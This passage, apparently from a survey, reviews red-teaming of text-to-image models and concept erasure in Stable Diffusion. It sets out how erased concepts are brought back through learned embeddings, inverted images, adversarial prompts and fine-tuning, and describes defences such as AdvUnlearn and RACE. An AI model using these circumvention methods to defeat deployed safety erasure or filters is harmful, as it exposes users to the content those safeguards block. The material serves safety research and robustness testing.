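| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5 | 23.6 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8 | 45.4 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7 | 49.6 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 37.0 |

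People confirmed far fewer successes than Gemma or LLaVA Guard did. Part of the gap arises because the automatic judges could find harm in any of three images per prompt, while people assessed single pairs. Gemma also guided the search, so the program was partly optimizing for Gemma's verdicts. Ma and colleagues conclude that their prompts look benign and "reliably elicit" harmful pictures, which is hard to reconcile with majority votes that confirmed success in 11% to 15% of cases. One of their example prompts openly asks for a bloody scene. Their claim that ADVPIE outperforms rival systems has better support, since people also ranked it above those systems, including the one from *ART*, on all four models.

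Unlike volunteers, automated search can cover a list of harms evenly and start again whenever a developer changes the model. But it can only find what its detectors recognise. *ART* acknowledges that mostly North Americans labelled the training data for one of its detectors, and that three researchers from Asia labelled the data for two others. None of these detectors would be likely to flag a left-handed wave. People also invent approaches that no one has listed, as the Nibbler comments showed.

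*From Seed to Harvest* tries to combine the two. Four language models rewrote 1,000 Nibbler prompts into 27,650 new ones in about 12 hours, using seven approaches that the researchers drew from the participants' notes. The new set mentions 535 places, compared with 58 in the original. Much of that increase comes from having 28 times as many prompts, although language models also mentioned 186 places in just 1,000 prompts written without the list of approaches. Adding place names is easier than knowing what offends people there, and the paper warns that some of the new prompts may rely on stereotypes.

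### How instructions change the results

People and programs both start from written instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined how much the wording matters. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 respects, such as length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they defined harm or gave examples. Some just told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others were more than 500 words long.

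They then took five real sets of instructions written for human testers and had an AI model adapt each one to three types of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model used each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers ran every attack against five language models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model scored the 20,812 usable results.

Instructions that named a broad type of harm succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 16.1% at the middle level of detail and 17.3% for a specific harm. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm, because naming a serious danger tended to provoke refusals, while the most specific instructions succeeded most often for psychological harm. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%.

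Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% and 18.7%. Both results are weaker evidence than the ones about detail, because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, and other differences among those sets could be responsible. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

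The study used no human testers or image models, so its percentages are weak evidence about a competition like Nibbler. Its argument about coverage applies more readily. Feffer and colleagues found that changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not far below the 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that a low count of some harm is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that a published success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the instructions.

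The two human collections are consistent with this, but don't prove it. Nibbler's form listed four types of harm, with definitions and examples, and more than half the entries were sexual. The students in *Going PLACES* filled in a similar form, but their workshops encouraged them to draw on local metaphors and symbols, and they mostly reported stereotypes. The two groups were also different people in different countries, so the workshops may explain only part of the difference in what they reported.

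### The cost to testers

Looking at violent or sexual pictures for hours can harm the viewer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers with content moderators, who review reported posts for social media companies. The diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder include repeated exposure to traumatic material at work, and moderators have cited this in lawsuits against their employers.

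A moderator reviews what somebody else has made, but a red teamer has to think up disturbing content, get the model to produce it, document how harmful it is, and then start again (*When Testing AI Tests Us*, 2025). *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do both kinds of work, found that red teaming can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Some testers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at the job. One worker in the study could no longer watch programmes involving violence or danger to children.

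A tester in the same study found it a relief to work from a prepared list of prompts, because "I didn't come up with this". Prepared lists are an easy way to protect testers during routine testing, but they would not have worked for Nibbler, which needed people to come up with the prompts.

Organisers have borrowed other measures from content moderation. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study by the AI company Anthropic, researchers interviewed professionals who had managed such work. They recommended support groups for testers and personal "resilience plans" that set limits on the work a person takes on. The researchers also surveyed the people reviewing the conversations, and most said they generally enjoyed the task. However, these reviewers were reading text rather than looking at images, and people who find such work upsetting may leave before they fill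 in a survey.

Nibbler's organisers told participants to set their own limits, gave them an email address for the team, and linked to guides on handling traumatic images. The professional raters had access to support, and their screen blurred each picture until they chose to see it. *Going PLACES* let students drop out at any time without penalty and, in Punjab, paid for a counsellor. About 39% of the students there used the service. Organisers can't get a comparable measure of how many volunteers needed help from links to guides.

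Automation reduces this exposure, as *ART* argues, but people still have to check the output. Feffer and colleagues report that reviewing their results meant reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Ma and colleagues' three annotators assessed 3,520 prompt-image pairs, all produced by programs searching for harmful pictures.

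## Concept erasure in Stable Diffusion, and the tests that brought erased content back

In 2023 several research groups tried to change Stable Diffusion itself, rather than filter its prompts or outputs, so that it could no longer draw a chosen concept, such as nudity, a type of object or a particular actor. Before the end of that year, a team led from New York University had tested seven of these erasure methods and recovered erased content from models altered by each one. Later work has mostly investigated whether the concepts were ever removed from the models' weights.

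### Erased Stable Diffusion

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used it to turn Stable Diffusion away from a concept, starting from nothing but the concept's name. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), works with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as the original, and the other learns. For a half-finished image, the original predicts the noise twice: once with no prompt, written ε(∅), and once with the concept's name as the prompt, written ε(c). When the learning copy receives the concept's name, its own prediction has to match this target:

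target = ε(∅) − η × (ε(c) − ε(∅))

The bracketed term is what the name adds to the prediction, as in the guidance formula. The minus sign reverses that addition, and η (eta) sets the strength of the reversal.

If the original model predicts ε(∅) = 0.2 and ε(c) = 0.5 for one value in the image, then with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The name now lowers the prediction by 0.3 instead of raising it by the same amount. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the change. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model would use 1.1 for this value. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, it will use 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7.

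Both terms in the target have to come from the original model. If they came from the edited copy after it had learned to predict −0.1 for the concept, the target would become 0.2 − 1 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = 0.5. This is the original prediction, so further training would undo the erasure.

The method needs no photographs because the copy being trained generates partly denoised images of the concept, and the original model supplies the targets. Training takes 1,000 steps, with one image per step. Gandikota and colleagues say that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours.

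The target follows from a statement about probabilities. The edited model should produce each image x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P(x) is the original model's probability of producing the image, and P(c | x) is the probability that the image shows the concept. Bayes' rule turns P(c | x) into P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x). Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to the image, removes P(c), which is the same for every image, and leaves

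∇ log P(x) − η × (∇ log P(x | c) − ∇ log P(x))

A diffusion model's noise prediction is this kind of gradient multiplied by a factor that is the same for every term, so replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the ESD target.

Under the formula, images of the concept become rarer, but their probability never reaches zero. Suppose the original model was equally likely to draw two images, and P(c | x) is 0.9 for one and 0.01 for the other. With η = 1, the edited model should draw the second 90 times as often as the first. Training uses only the concept's name as a prompt, so any effect on other inputs depends on the change spreading to them.

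How far the erasure spreads depends on which weights the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt acts on the image, and mainly affects prompts that name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. Another version, ESD-u, changes the other layers, so it weakens a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They recommend this version for nudity. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed features from other artists' styles.

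### Editing the weights in one calculation

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), by several of the same researchers, replaces the training with a single calculation. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the prompt's embedding by matrices, which are grids of weights, and uses the results to steer the image. The method, UCE, looks for a new matrix W that gives the erased concept the output that another concept used to have, while changing a list of protected concepts as little as possible. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) writes the quantity to minimise as

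Σ_erased ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_protected ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

where c_i and c_j are the embeddings of the concepts and v_i is the substitute output. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly, which is why researchers call this "closed-form" editing:

W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

An invented example with single numbers shows the compromise. Let W_old be 2. The concept to be erased has the embedding 1, so its output is 2, and the developer wants to change that to 0.5. A protected concept has the embedding 2 and the output 4. The best W is (0.5 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 1.7. The erased concept's output falls only to 1.7, and the protected concept's output falls to 3.4. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so unrelated concepts interfere much less, but closely related ones can still conflict.

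*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works in any model with this kind of cross-attention layer. MACE, an extension, trains a small add-on for each concept and merges the add-ons with a closed-form step. It can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but it depends on the denoising process, so it doesn't work on models that generate images as a sequence of units.

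### Steering at run time

The simplest run-time method is the negative prompt, which puts a description of the unwanted concept where the guidance formula normally has no prompt. The program then steers away from that description. *Safe Latent Diffusion* instead adds a separate safety term:

guided noise = ε(∅) + s × (ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ × (ε(S) − ε(∅)))

Here p is the user's prompt and S is a fixed list of unsafe subjects, such as violence, nudity and drug use. The factor μ is zero for any value where ε(p) exceeds ε(S) by a set margin, so the method doesn't alter parts of the image that are already moving away from the unsafe subjects. Suppose ε(∅) is 0.2, ε(p) is 0.5, ε(S) is 0.6, s is 3 and μ is 1. The program uses 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.1 instead of the 1.1 it would use without the method.

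The method has four strength settings. The weakest usually removes superficial blood spatter but not severe injuries. All except the strongest take effect only after 7 to 15 steps, so that the composition can form first.

### The I2P prompts and the first results

The I2P prompts come from the same paper. The researchers searched Lexica, the gallery of generated pictures, for 26 words and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They collected the prompts used to make up to 250 images per search and removed duplicates. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a list of banned words would miss most of them.

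Stable Diffusion 1.4 nevertheless produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, according to two automatic classifiers. The rate was 35% for sexual prompts, 43% for violent ones and 52% for shocking ones. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the search for prompts favoured those whose pictures already matched the unsafe terms. A negative prompt cut the overall rate to 18%, and the strongest setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion* cut it to 9%. The researchers estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is also about 9%, so perhaps few of the images still flagged were inappropriate.

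Gandikota and colleagues ran the same prompts but counted only images with exposed body parts. The original model produced 796, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417 and ESD-u produced 134. They also tried stronger settings and measured how well a classifier could still recognise ordinary objects in the edited model's images.

| Strength (η) | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
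|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole classes of object were harder to erase cleanly. Across ten classes, recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, while recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches stayed recognisable 54.2% of the time, because the model dropped the crosses but went on drawing the buildings. French horns almost disappeared, but recognition of the other nine classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%.

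No one tried to recover the erased concept in these tests, but the paper's abstract claims that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

### Seven methods against learned embeddings

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they could find up to September 2023. The methods included ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation, negative prompts, *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia. Forget-Me-Not weakens the model's attention to the concept's name. Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce a substitute for the concept while protecting the weights that matter most for other images.

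The testers could read each model's weights but did not change them. They had example pictures of the erased concepts and a fair amount of computing power. They compared prompts that named the concept with learned embeddings, which are inputs made of numbers instead of words. Automatic classifiers then checked 500 images per case for the object or person, and the table gives the percentage recognised.

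| Method | Objects, named | Objects, learned embedding | People, named | People, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*, medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

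The unedited model scored 77.9% on objects and 90.9% on people. All seven methods gave some protection when the prompt named the concept, though negative prompts gave much less than the others. With learned embeddings, average recognition of erased objects rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. For erased people, the paper reports a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, although its figures for the seven methods average 65.6%.

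In Pham and colleagues' nudity tests, the average count of detected body parts was 99.75 for the original model, 26.2 after erasure and 170.93 with learned embeddings. Every input in the attack contained an embedding for nudity, while many I2P prompts don't ask for it, so the last figure doesn't mean that erasure had made the models worse than the original. Such counts are also hard to compare between papers. Pham and colleagues found exposed body parts in 382 of the original model's I2P images, while Gandikota and colleagues found them in 796 with the same prompts, model and detector.

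Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but their detailed results show less success against some of them. Against Forget-Me-Not, the attack produced no recognisable churches or English springer spaniels and almost no chainsaws. Forget-Me-Not may have removed these objects more thoroughly, or it may have damaged the model more generally, and recognition rates alone don't show which. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was also hard to circumvent, but it can change a picture beyond recognition.

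The paper explains erasure as a kind of "input filtering", in which the model stops responding to certain names but can still draw what they stood for. In one test that directly supports this, an embedding learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style in the original model. The edited model had apparently kept the original's way of representing the style and lost only the link from the painter's name.

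### Does its return prove that a concept was never removed?

Hobbyists use learned embeddings to make a model generate something new, so an embedding might cause it to assemble a concept it had never learned. In that case, using an embedding to bring back an erased concept would not show whether the erasure had worked.

Pham and colleagues anticipated this and ran two checks. They compared concepts well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts probably absent from it. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. In both checks, learned embeddings worked much worse for the missing concepts, which is good evidence that the erased models had retained some knowledge of the erased concepts.

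Pham and colleagues' experiment with digits doesn't show that everything the attack recovered had survived in the weights. Nudity also differs from a missing digit because a model may be able to assemble it from safe images, as Friedrich and colleagues' experiment with filtered training data suggested. A fair test would compare the erased model with one that had never trained on the concept, instead of expecting the attack to fail every time. That comparison is expensive for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, which is presumably why Pham and colleagues used digits.

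The attack also has limited practical use. Users of hosted systems normally cannot enter an embedding, and anyone with the weights can more simply fine-tune the model on pictures of the erased concept, which Pham and colleagues call a trivial way to undo erasure, or, in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.4, download the original model. Learned embeddings are therefore most useful for testing a developer's claim that a concept has been erased.

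### Inputs made without the erased model

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, measured how much the attack's success depends on access to the erased model. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and frogs, using ESD, UCE and Receler (which includes adversarial training). They prepared inputs on the erased model itself in the white-box tests and on the unedited original in the black-box tests, then tried them all on the erased model. The table shows the percentage of resulting images in which an automatic detector found the erased object.

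| Input | Access to erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Black-box | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | Black-box | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | White-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding | Black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Inverted image, no prompt | White-box | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted image, no prompt | Black-box | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

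Embeddings learned without access to the erased model succeeded less than half as often against ESD and UCE as those learned with access, and did no better than plain prompts against Receler. A stronger black-box version raised the rates to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but changed little for Receler. Even the black-box test assumes that the system accepts an embedding, so it realistically models an app that lets users load their own, but not a service that accepts only text.

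An inverted image is starting noise from which the model can redraw a particular picture. Editing programs compute this noise to change one part of a photograph and keep the rest. The results may overstate how badly erasure failed, because the starting noise already contains information about the picture, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that turns the noise back into an airplane may be reconstructing that picture, and might never draw an airplane from ordinary noise.

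*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) partly answers this objection. It measured how likely the starting noise was to arise by chance, and found that erased models could accurately redraw pictures of the erased concept from likely noise. Several different samples of starting noise could lead to the same picture. These results leave open how well a model could redraw an object it had never learned.

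Weng and colleagues also propose a repair, IRECE. Partway through generation, it finds the region of the image most closely associated with the erased concept, replaces that region with fresh noise and resumes generation. In the white-box test with inverted images, IRECE cut the detection rate to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. Like other run-time safeguards, it mainly suits a company that hosts an image editor and controls the code.

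### Removal or suppression

Some methods never aimed to remove a concept completely. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) defines forgetting as the "disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", which means breaking the link between a word and its picture. The paper uses this definition because it lets the model keep as much of its general ability as possible. By that standard, the method hasn't failed if a learned embedding brings the concept back.

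In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model that can still draw a concept but is no longer led to it by the prompt, and a model that has lost the ability to draw it. They compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles, using several independent tests. One test used learned embeddings, and another had the erased model finish an image that the original model had started. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

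| Method | Erased concept, named | Erased concept, learned embedding | Erased concept, original drew first 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

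RECE repeats a closed-form edit several times, and STEREO combines fine-tuning with a search for adversarial prompts. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.

All seven methods appear to work almost perfectly when the prompt names the concept. Their results differ more on the other tests, and the methods that best resist recovery also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. A model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly, which could explain part of that resistance but not all of it. Gradient ascent left unrelated concepts recognisable about half the time, but the erased ones came back in under 4% of images in these tests.

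As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of erasure by gradient ascent or task vectors, the model tended to replace the concept with one particular alternative. ESD gave more varied replacements, much like the images a model generates with no prompt. Lu and colleagues take the consistent replacements as a sign that the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer generate it and produces something similar instead. They caution that the pattern isn't reliable enough to classify a method on its own.

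No single test found every surviving concept. Learned embeddings were the most effective overall, but adding extra noise during generation sometimes brought back a concept, such as a church, when embeddings had failed. Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the image closest to the concept, which gave it an advantage. In another test, the erased models filled in a missing part of a picture, and the classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. The researchers gave the classifier the whole picture, including the part they had left in place, so these scores probably overstate what the models restored.

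### When unrelated training brings a concept back

The clearest evidence of suppression comes from fine-tuning that wasn't meant to recover anything. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog, as a hobbyist might. The share of the ESD model's test images that showed a gun rose from 2% to 24%. The dog pictures contained no information about guns, so the ability to draw guns must have been in the weights already, and the objection to learned embeddings doesn't apply.

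The effect varied with the fine-tuning technique and the erasure method. Two other common techniques raised ESD's rate only to 6% and 10%. The technique that took ESD to 24% raised UCE's rate from 8% to 10% and Forget-Me-Not's from 26% to 30%. All these rates are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each is based on about 50 images. The smallest changes could therefore come from a single image, but ESD's rise to 24% is much too large for that. After fine-tuning, the success rate of one type of adversarial prompt against ESD rose from 20% to 51%, while that of another fell from 47% to 24%.

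Li and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads, the small parallel units inside the attention layers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes some heads a lot and others, the stable heads, hardly at all. After erased models were fine-tuned, the outputs of their stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of their other heads. Li and colleagues conclude that an erasure stored in the stable heads is easily undone. Their method, SHACE, first fine-tunes the original model on unrelated subjects to identify the 30 most stable heads, then erases the concept without changing them.

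With SHACE, no test images showed a gun before the dog training and 6% did afterwards. When Li and colleagues used the same erasure without protecting any heads, the rate rose from zero to 34%. Protecting either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept the final rate to 4%, so on plain prompts protecting some heads helped, regardless of which ones. The choice of heads did affect resistance to adversarial prompts. After the dog training, these succeeded 16% of the time against SHACE, compared with 42% when random heads were protected and 38% when the least stable ones were.

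SHACE is meant to prevent erased concepts from returning by accident. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight-editing methods can guarantee protection against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself. They recommend that developers recheck erasure after each later round of training.

### Agents that devise the tests

All these studies chose their tests in advance, so a developer could tune an erasure method to pass them. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses a group of AI agents to choose the tests. The system, STACE, starts with a library of research paper summaries. One agent proposes a way the erased concept might still appear. Another criticises the proposal for being unoriginal, impractical or vague, and the first revises it. A third agent writes and runs the code,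 and an automatic judge inspects the images. A summary of the results then informs the next proposal. By default, the system makes ten proposals and tries each one ten times.

Xue and colleagues compared STACE with five other automated methods on ten erased concepts, with 100 images per concept. With STACE, the erased concept appeared in 51.1% of images on average. Ring-A-Bell, which searches for adversarial prompts, came second with a reported average of 45.9%, but its ten published scores average 48.9%, so STACE's real lead is probably about two percentage points. Asking GPT-5 for adversarial prompts brought the concept back in 12.6% of images.

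The results behind these averages vary widely by concept. STACE did best on Van Gogh's style, where it scored 90% compared with 57% for the next best method, and on two copyrighted characters that the other methods seldom recovered. It scored 67% on nudity, below Ring-A-Bell's 84%, and only 20% on violence, where JailFuzzer reached 69%. A developer testing mainly for violent images would learn more from the older tools.

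The models in that comparison may also have been easy to attack. Xue and colleagues trained ESD for 200 "epochs". If an epoch is one training step, which seems likely, that is a fifth of the training Gandikota and colleagues used. Xue and colleagues tested the effect of training length by measuring the share of proposals that brought the concept back at least once in ten tries. It was 68% at 200 epochs and 39% at 500. For the other erasure methods, the share ranged from 34% (MACE) to 68%. For ESD on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, the share was lower, at 32.5%.

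The debate between the agents contributed little. Without the critic, 63% of proposals succeeded, compared with 68% after two rounds of criticism and 62% after three. STACE cost about 19 cents to run for each successful proposal, and usually found a weakness in ESD within its first two attempts. It also writes a report on which approaches worked, so that developers can see what to repair. Xue and colleagues warn that the same system could serve as an automated attack tool, and encourage its users to responsibly disclose the weaknesses they find.

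## AdvUnlearn: using attacks to train a more robust erasure

An attack that brings back an erased concept gives the developer an example of an input that the erasure failed to cover. Adversarial training uses such examples: a program attacks the model during training, and the model learns to resist the attacks that work. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to concept erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and named their method AdvUnlearn. Researchers still compare newer methods with it.

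### Attack and repair in alternation

AdvUnlearn builds on ESD, which trains only on the concept's name, so other inputs that lead to the same picture may still work. AdvUnlearn searches for those inputs as it trains, which gives it two problems to solve, one inside the other:

outer step: find the weights θ that minimise L_erase(θ, c\*) + γ × L_keep(θ)

inner step: find the input c\* that minimises L_attack(θ, c′), among inputs c′ close to the concept's name c

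The inner step leaves the weights alone and looks for the input that best revives the concept in the current model. It compares two noise predictions for the same half-finished image:

L_attack(θ, c′) = ‖ε_θ(c′) − ε_original(c)‖²

If this number is small, the edited model responds to c′ almost as the original model responded to the concept's name. The outer step then keeps that input, c\*, fixed and changes the weights, applying ESD's target to it instead of to the name. The search restarts after each change because an input that worked on the old weights may fail on the new ones. Training takes 1,000 rounds.

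The earlier ESD example shows how the two steps interact. For one value in the image, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for the concept, and ESD has taught the edited model to predict −0.1 for the concept's name. The attack loss for the name is (−0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.36. If the search finds another input for which the edited model predicts 0.45, the attack loss falls to (0.45 − 0.5)² = 0.0025, so the concept is almost back. If the original model also predicts 0.5 for this input, ESD's target for it is −0.1, and the erasure loss is (0.45 + 0.1)² = 0.3025, a large error that the next update reduces.

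L_keep penalizes changes to ordinary pictures. It is the average squared difference between the edited and original models' predictions on harmless prompts, and γ sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues used 243 such prompts, each asking for a photo of an everyday object, and drew five at random in each round. They first had GPT-4 remove any prompt that might lead to nudity, because otherwise the penalty would protect some of what the outer step is meant to erase. The final attack success rate was 38.03% without this filter and 21.13% with it.

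### Results for nudity

To test the edited models, Zhang and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack that several of them helped develop. The attack searches for text that makes a model produce the erased concept again, but its measure of success differs from the one used in training. They checked the resulting images with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, and computed FID from 10,000 images made from ordinary captions.

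| Method | Part of the model trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training, no penalty | Denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding attacks alone to ESD's training made the model harder to attack but made its ordinary pictures much worse. Adding the penalty restored most of the lost image quality but removed about 70% of the gain in robustness. The researchers got a large gain in robustness with an FID close to ESD's only when they trained the text encoder instead of the denoising network.

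Plain ESD on the text encoder had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but its FID of 59.10 shows that it badly damaged ordinary pictures. Attacks on EraseDiff, another erasure method in the same study, succeeded only 2.11% of the time, but its FID was 233.31, and it drew much the same picture whatever the prompt.

AdvUnlearn's pictures stayed fairly realistic but followed their prompts less closely, which FID doesn't measure. The CLIP score, which estimates how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.311 for the original model to 0.302 for ESD and 0.290 for AdvUnlearn. Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and prompt matching by changing the penalty's weight. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 raised the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, but also raised the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.3 for nudity.

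AdvUnlearn worked better on narrower concepts. Attack success for churches fell from 60% with ESD to 6% with AdvUnlearn, and for Van Gogh's style it fell from 36% to 2%. FID was below 18.1 in both cases.

### Why the text encoder is the better place

Every prompt reaches the denoising network through the text encoder, so retraining the encoder can change the effect of many wordings at once. The encoder is also smaller, so training converges sooner. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the parts of the model responsible for a visual concept are concentrated in the text encoder but spread widely across the denoising network, where it is harder to change one concept without disturbing others.

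The number of encoder layers that need retraining depends on the concept. For objects and styles, retraining the first layer was enough, but for nudity, protection kept improving as the researchers retrained more layers. They conclude that nudity is harder to erase robustly, which is plausible because many descriptions of people can produce nude images without mentioning nudity.

A retrained encoder can also be moved to another model that uses the same kind of encoder. But if a model is downloadable, anyone with the files can just as easily put the original encoder back. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoising network's weights, so the model can still generate the erased concept if it gets a suitable embedding. The method is therefore best suited to a hosted service that accepts only text, where users can't replace or bypass the encoder.

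### Learned embeddings, other models and training time

Pham and colleagues had used learned embeddings to attack seven erasure methods. Against AdvUnlearn, the same technique succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 24% to 48% of the time for the four objects tested, compared with 4% to 14% for UnlearnDiffAtk on those objects. Zhang and colleagues point out that an embedding can take values that no word produces, so the attacker has more inputs to choose from.

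AdvUnlearn's own search also works on embeddings instead of real words. Training on one kind of embedding attack evidently did not fully protect the model against another, which learns its embedding from pictures of the concept.

Moving the encoder to other models gave mixed results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model used in training, it cut attack success from 95.74% to 16.20%. It cut the rate less on two customised models, from 83.10% to 42.96% on Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper. FID also rose by about four points on each. Customising presumably changed how these models respond to embeddings, so a developer who reuses a retrained encoder needs to repeat the attack tests on the new model.

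The repeated search makes training slow. Each round took 78.57 seconds on one graphics card, or about 22 hours for 1,000 rounds. A faster variant improves the adversarial input only once per round. It took 12.13 seconds a round, or under three and a half hours in total, and attacks on the resulting model succeeded 28.87% of the time. This rate and the full method's are consistent with a test set of 142 prompts, in which case the faster variant failed on 41 prompts and the full method on 30. For many developers, the additional failures would be a reasonable trade-off for saving more than 18 hours.

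### RACE: a cheaper search

Kim, Min and Yang, in *R.A.C.E* (2024), also add attacks to ESD's training, but they retrain the denoising network and simplify the search for attacks. Earlier attacks searched for an input that worked across a wide range of denoising steps. Kim and colleagues found that searching at a single step could make an ESD model generate nudity again, and this takes little enough computation to repeat throughout training.

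The search makes a small change δ to the concept's embedding. Training then reduces

‖ε_θ(c + δ) − target(c)‖²

where target(c) is ESD's usual target for the unaltered name. The model thus learns the same harmless response for a whole neighbourhood of embeddings around the concept. Kim and colleagues compared this with using the altered embedding in ESD's target as well. Leaving the target alone reduced the rate of nudity on I2P prompts from 8% to 5% and improved FID from 33.12 to 25.16. The target matters here because RACE, unlike AdvUnlearn, has no separate penalty for changing harmless pictures.

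RACE reduced the success of the leading white-box attack on nudity by 30%, according to the paper. An attacker may still find a suitable embedding outside the neighbourhood, but enlarging the neighbourhood would include the embeddings of harmless concepts.

### Erasure without attacks in training

Three methods from the second half of 2026 are designed to make erasure robust without searching for attacks. They are based on different explanations of why erased concepts come back.

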